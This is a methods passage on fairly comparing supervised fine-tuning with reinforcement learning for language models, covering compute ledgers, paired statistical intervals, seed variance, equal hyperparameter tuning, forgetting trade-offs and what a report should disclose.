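Suppose Teacher SFT scores 67%, Base RFT 68%, Refreshed RFT 70%, RL-copy SFT 72.5% and RL 73%. RL leads Teacher SFT by 6 points. If the two RFT arms are used as the intermediate steps, 1 point comes from changing the author of the responses, 2 from resampling and 3 from the RL update. If RL-copy SFT is used instead, changing the author accounts for 5.5 points and the RL update for only 0.5. Training on the responses RL ends up writing recovers most of its lead, but the RFT arms didn't produce those responses on their own. Both calculations are correct, and reporting only one could make the gap seem mostly due to the data or mostly due to the algorithm.

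### A ledger of data and cost

The SFT arms match one another on prompts and almost match on responses per prompt, but no design can match SFT to RL on every count, so the researcher should record them all. Here a base-model or RL response averages 1,000 tokens and a teacher response 2,000. Compute is in units of $10^{18}$ operations, assuming the usual $2N$ operations per generated token and $6N$ per training token for a model with $N$ parameters.

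| | Teacher SFT | Base RFT | Refreshed RFT | RL-copy SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Responses sampled | 50,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 | 50,000 | 320,000 |
| Correct responses | 40,000 | 160,000 | 190,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Responses trained on | 40,000 | 40,000 | 37,500 | 40,000 | 320,000 |
| Training tokens (millions) | 80 | 40 | 37.5 | 40 | 320 |
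| Optimizer steps | 400 | 400 | 375 | 400 | 400 |
| Compute to produce the data | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 21.3 | 5.1 |
| Compute to train | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 15.4 |
| Total compute | 10.2 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 20.5 |

The compute counted for data includes generating rejected responses. For RL-copy SFT, it also includes the whole RL run, so this arm uses the most compute of the five. Teacher SFT uses half as much compute as RL, but it would appear to use less than a fifth as much if the teacher's sampling were left out.

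Published compute estimates often omit the computation used to generate the training data. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* counts the computation for training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions but not for writing them. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so writing the 46,000 solutions would have taken roughly $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations, compared with $3.6\times10^{19}$ for the paper's shorter pipeline. The omission doesn't favor that pipeline over LUFFY, which used the same solutions, but it would matter in a comparison with RL alone.

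*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of SFT data for agents, keeps separate totals for everything the teacher generated and for the tokens that remained for training. For a teacher available only through a paid service, it adds up the price of input, cached input and output tokens, then converts dollars to computer time at $20 per hour for an eight-GPU machine. If the teacher in the example cost $2 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million input tokens, its 100 million output tokens and about 10 million input tokens would cost $205, or about 10 machine-hours.

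Several runs can also share one teacher's responses. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which measures the energy used in distillation, the teacher generates each dataset once, and students of several sizes then train on it. A report can divide the resources used for generation among the runs, but it should also give the total, since someone repeating a single run would need the full amount.

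### How many questions and how many runs

Suppose the test has 300 questions and two models each answer about 70% correctly. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/300}$, or 2.6 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2}$ times that, about 3.7 points. A 95% interval around a 3-point gap would run from −4.3 to 10.3 points. Because that interval includes zero, a 3-point gap would not be enough to show which model is better.

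Both models answer the same questions, though, so a paired analysis can use the difference between their scores on each question. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those differences divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of questions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the formulas for both methods. If only RL is right on 12% of the questions and only Refreshed RFT on 9%, the differences have a variance of about 0.21, and the standard error is 2.6 points. This agrees with *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), whose rule of thumb, based on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, is that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score.

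Sampling several answers to each question reduces the error further. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With $K$ answers per question,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{pred}}/K}{N}$$

On MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. A split of the 0.21 into 0.04 for data and 0.17 for prediction would fit this pattern. The last column below gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap:

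| Analysis | Standard error, 300 questions | 95% interval around a 3-point gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 3.7 | −4.3 to 10.3 | 3,660 |
| Paired, one answer each | 2.6 | −2.2 to 8.2 | 1,830 |
| Paired, eight answers each | 1.4 | 0.2 to 5.8 | 530 |

Scores on small tests are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by about 3 percentage points.

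These intervals compare two particular trained models. A claim about training methods also has to allow for the differences between repeated training runs. *SD-Search* (2026) trained each of three search agents with five random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.8 points for two RL methods and 0.7 for an SFT method. If each arm in the example varied by 0.8 points, the standard error of the paired difference with eight answers per question would be:

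| Training runs per arm | 300 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With one run per arm and 300 questions, the interval around a 3-point gap includes zero. Three runs per arm and 1,000 questions narrow it to about 1.1 to 4.9 points. Testing all 15 models on 1,000 questions takes about a tenth of the compute of one RL run, so there is little reason to use fewer questions.

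Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary. The variation can also be far larger than 0.8 points. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO on easy prompts had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three seeds. With that much variation, three runs could not detect a 3-point gap, however many questions the test had.

Each new seed should repeat the whole procedure, including data generation. Chaudhry's RFT seeds all shared one set of base-model samples, so the spread between them doesn't include the variation from drawing a new set. In the five-arm design, each RL-copy run needs its own RL run to copy. All the models should also be tested on the same machine. When Chaudhry moved a model to a different machine, its answers to 6–10% of the problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse, even though the model always picked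 its most probable token.

Five arms give ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them may look significant by chance. A simple remedy is to name a few comparisons in advance and divide the 5% error rate among them. For three comparisons, the interval above widens to about 0.7 to 5.3. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how such corrections raise the number of questions needed. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, instead fits one statistical model to all the arms at once. This model can also account for groups of related questions, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

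### Equal tuning

A fair comparison tunes the learning rate separately for each method rather than using one rate for all, because the best rate can differ greatly between methods. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA adapter training with nine proposed improvements to it, and found that some of the best learning rates differed by a factor of ten. After tuning, all ten methods performed within 1–2% of one another, although earlier papers had reported large gains. Of 64 such papers, 46 had used a single fixed learning rate.

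Each arm should therefore get the same number of tuning trials over a range of settings that suits it. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, the researcher should extend the range, as *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) does in a comparison of optimizers. That paper also reports the gap before and after tuning, and the share that remains. If RL led by 6 points with default settings and by 3 after tuning, half of its lead would remain.

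The same number of tuning trials can take very different amounts of compute. Trying six learning rates takes about $17\times10^{18}$ operations for Base RFT, which can reuse its samples, and $123\times10^{18}$ for RL, which has to sample again each time. But SFT tuning can also take a lot of compute. Chaudhry's RFT arm on easy prompts used 53.1 GPU-hours, including a nine-setting search, compared with 18.5 for the untuned GRPO arm.

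A fair comparison also needs enough separate problems for choosing the settings. Chaudhry chose among the nine settings using 100 problems, where a score near 65% has a standard error of almost 5 points. On the mixed prompts, the nine scores ranged from 57% to 67%, so the top score could easily have been due to chance.

### Trade-off curves and the success criterion

If forgetting matters, picking the setting with the best score on the new task can be a serious mistake. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) compared two SFT settings for training Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. The one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on older abilities. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found that SFT caused the most forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU. With a different setting,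 SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

This is strong evidence that settings can produce much of an apparent difference in forgetting, but tuning may not always remove it. Shenfeld and colleagues compared dozens of settings and still found a better tradeoff for RL. The best approach is to plot every setting's gain on the new task against its change on older ones, as they did. If the two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on how much forgetting is acceptable. Both methods need about the same number of points, because a method with more noisy runs has more chances of a lucky result.

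When a project needs a single winner, Joshi and colleagues suggest two rules. One is to choose the setting with the largest sum,

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy from the base model. By this rule, the gentler tool-use setting wins by 8.24 points. The other is to maximize $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ among settings that lose no more than a fixed amount on older tasks. The researcher should choose the rule and the limit before seeing the results, because a different choice could reverse the winner.

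The same applies to the criterion for success. In the example, the criterion could be that RL beats Refreshed RFT if the corrected interval is entirely above zero, the average lead is at least 2 points, and RL loses no more than 1 point on older tasks. Chaudhry also wrote down which results would count against each hypothesis and kept a log of later changes.

A claim that two arms are equal needs its own criterion, since failing to find a difference may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose RL-copy SFT counts as matching RL if a 90% interval for the difference stays within 2 points of zero. With three runs per arm and 1,000 questions, the observed difference would have to be below about 0.4 points to meet that criterion.

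### Comparing algorithms and comparing recipes

The five-arm design tests which algorithm learns more from equal data. Developers usually want to know which full recipe produces the better model for a given budget. Both questions are legitimate, but the answer to one can be misleading about the other.

Matching the data limits Teacher SFT to eight responses per prompt, although RL's budget would be enough for twice as many. If the teacher's responses were already public, the same budget would be enough for five passes over them. Keeping only problems that the base model can solve allows a clean comparison, but it also puts Teacher SFT at a disadvantage by removing the hardest problems, on which a teacher could help most. Researchers comparing recipes should choose the prompts, number of responses and training length separately for each method, and should include SFT followed by RL among the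 candidates.

Which method performs better may also depend on the budget. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), SFT alone beats RL alone at small compute budgets, and the best way to divide compute between them depends on the budget and the quality of pre-training. The mathematical model is simplified, so its exact proportions shouldn't guide a real project, but its results are a good reason to test more than one budget. The budget can also be annotated data, as in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which divides a fixed amount between the two stages and reports noisy results for budgets below 5,000.

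A comparison can also fix the score and measure how much machine time each method needs to reach it. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, SFT on short teacher continuations reached 50.4% on a question-answering task in the equivalent of 0.37 machine-hours, while GRPO from the same starting model needed 1.67 to pass that score. This helps someone choose a recipe, but it doesn't show that SFT is the better algorithm. Both runs started from a model that had already learned from the teacher's full demonstrations, but only the SFT run then got more help from the teacher.

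### What a report must disclose

- Whether the comparison is between algorithms on equal data or between recipes on an equal budget.
- The source of the prompts, the rule for selecting them, and the base model's pass rate on them.
- The author of each set of responses, the sampling settings, and the number of responses rejected.
- The full ledger for every arm, including the teacher's sampling or the RL run behind the data.
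- The settings tried in each arm, the cost of trying them, and the problems used to choose among them.
- The score from every training run, with paired intervals and the number of comparisons made.
- The software versions and length limit, and for each arm the share of test responses that were cut off or had no readable answer.
- The results on older abilities at several settings, if the report makes any claim about forgetting.
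- The success criterion, the date it was set, and every later change to the plan.
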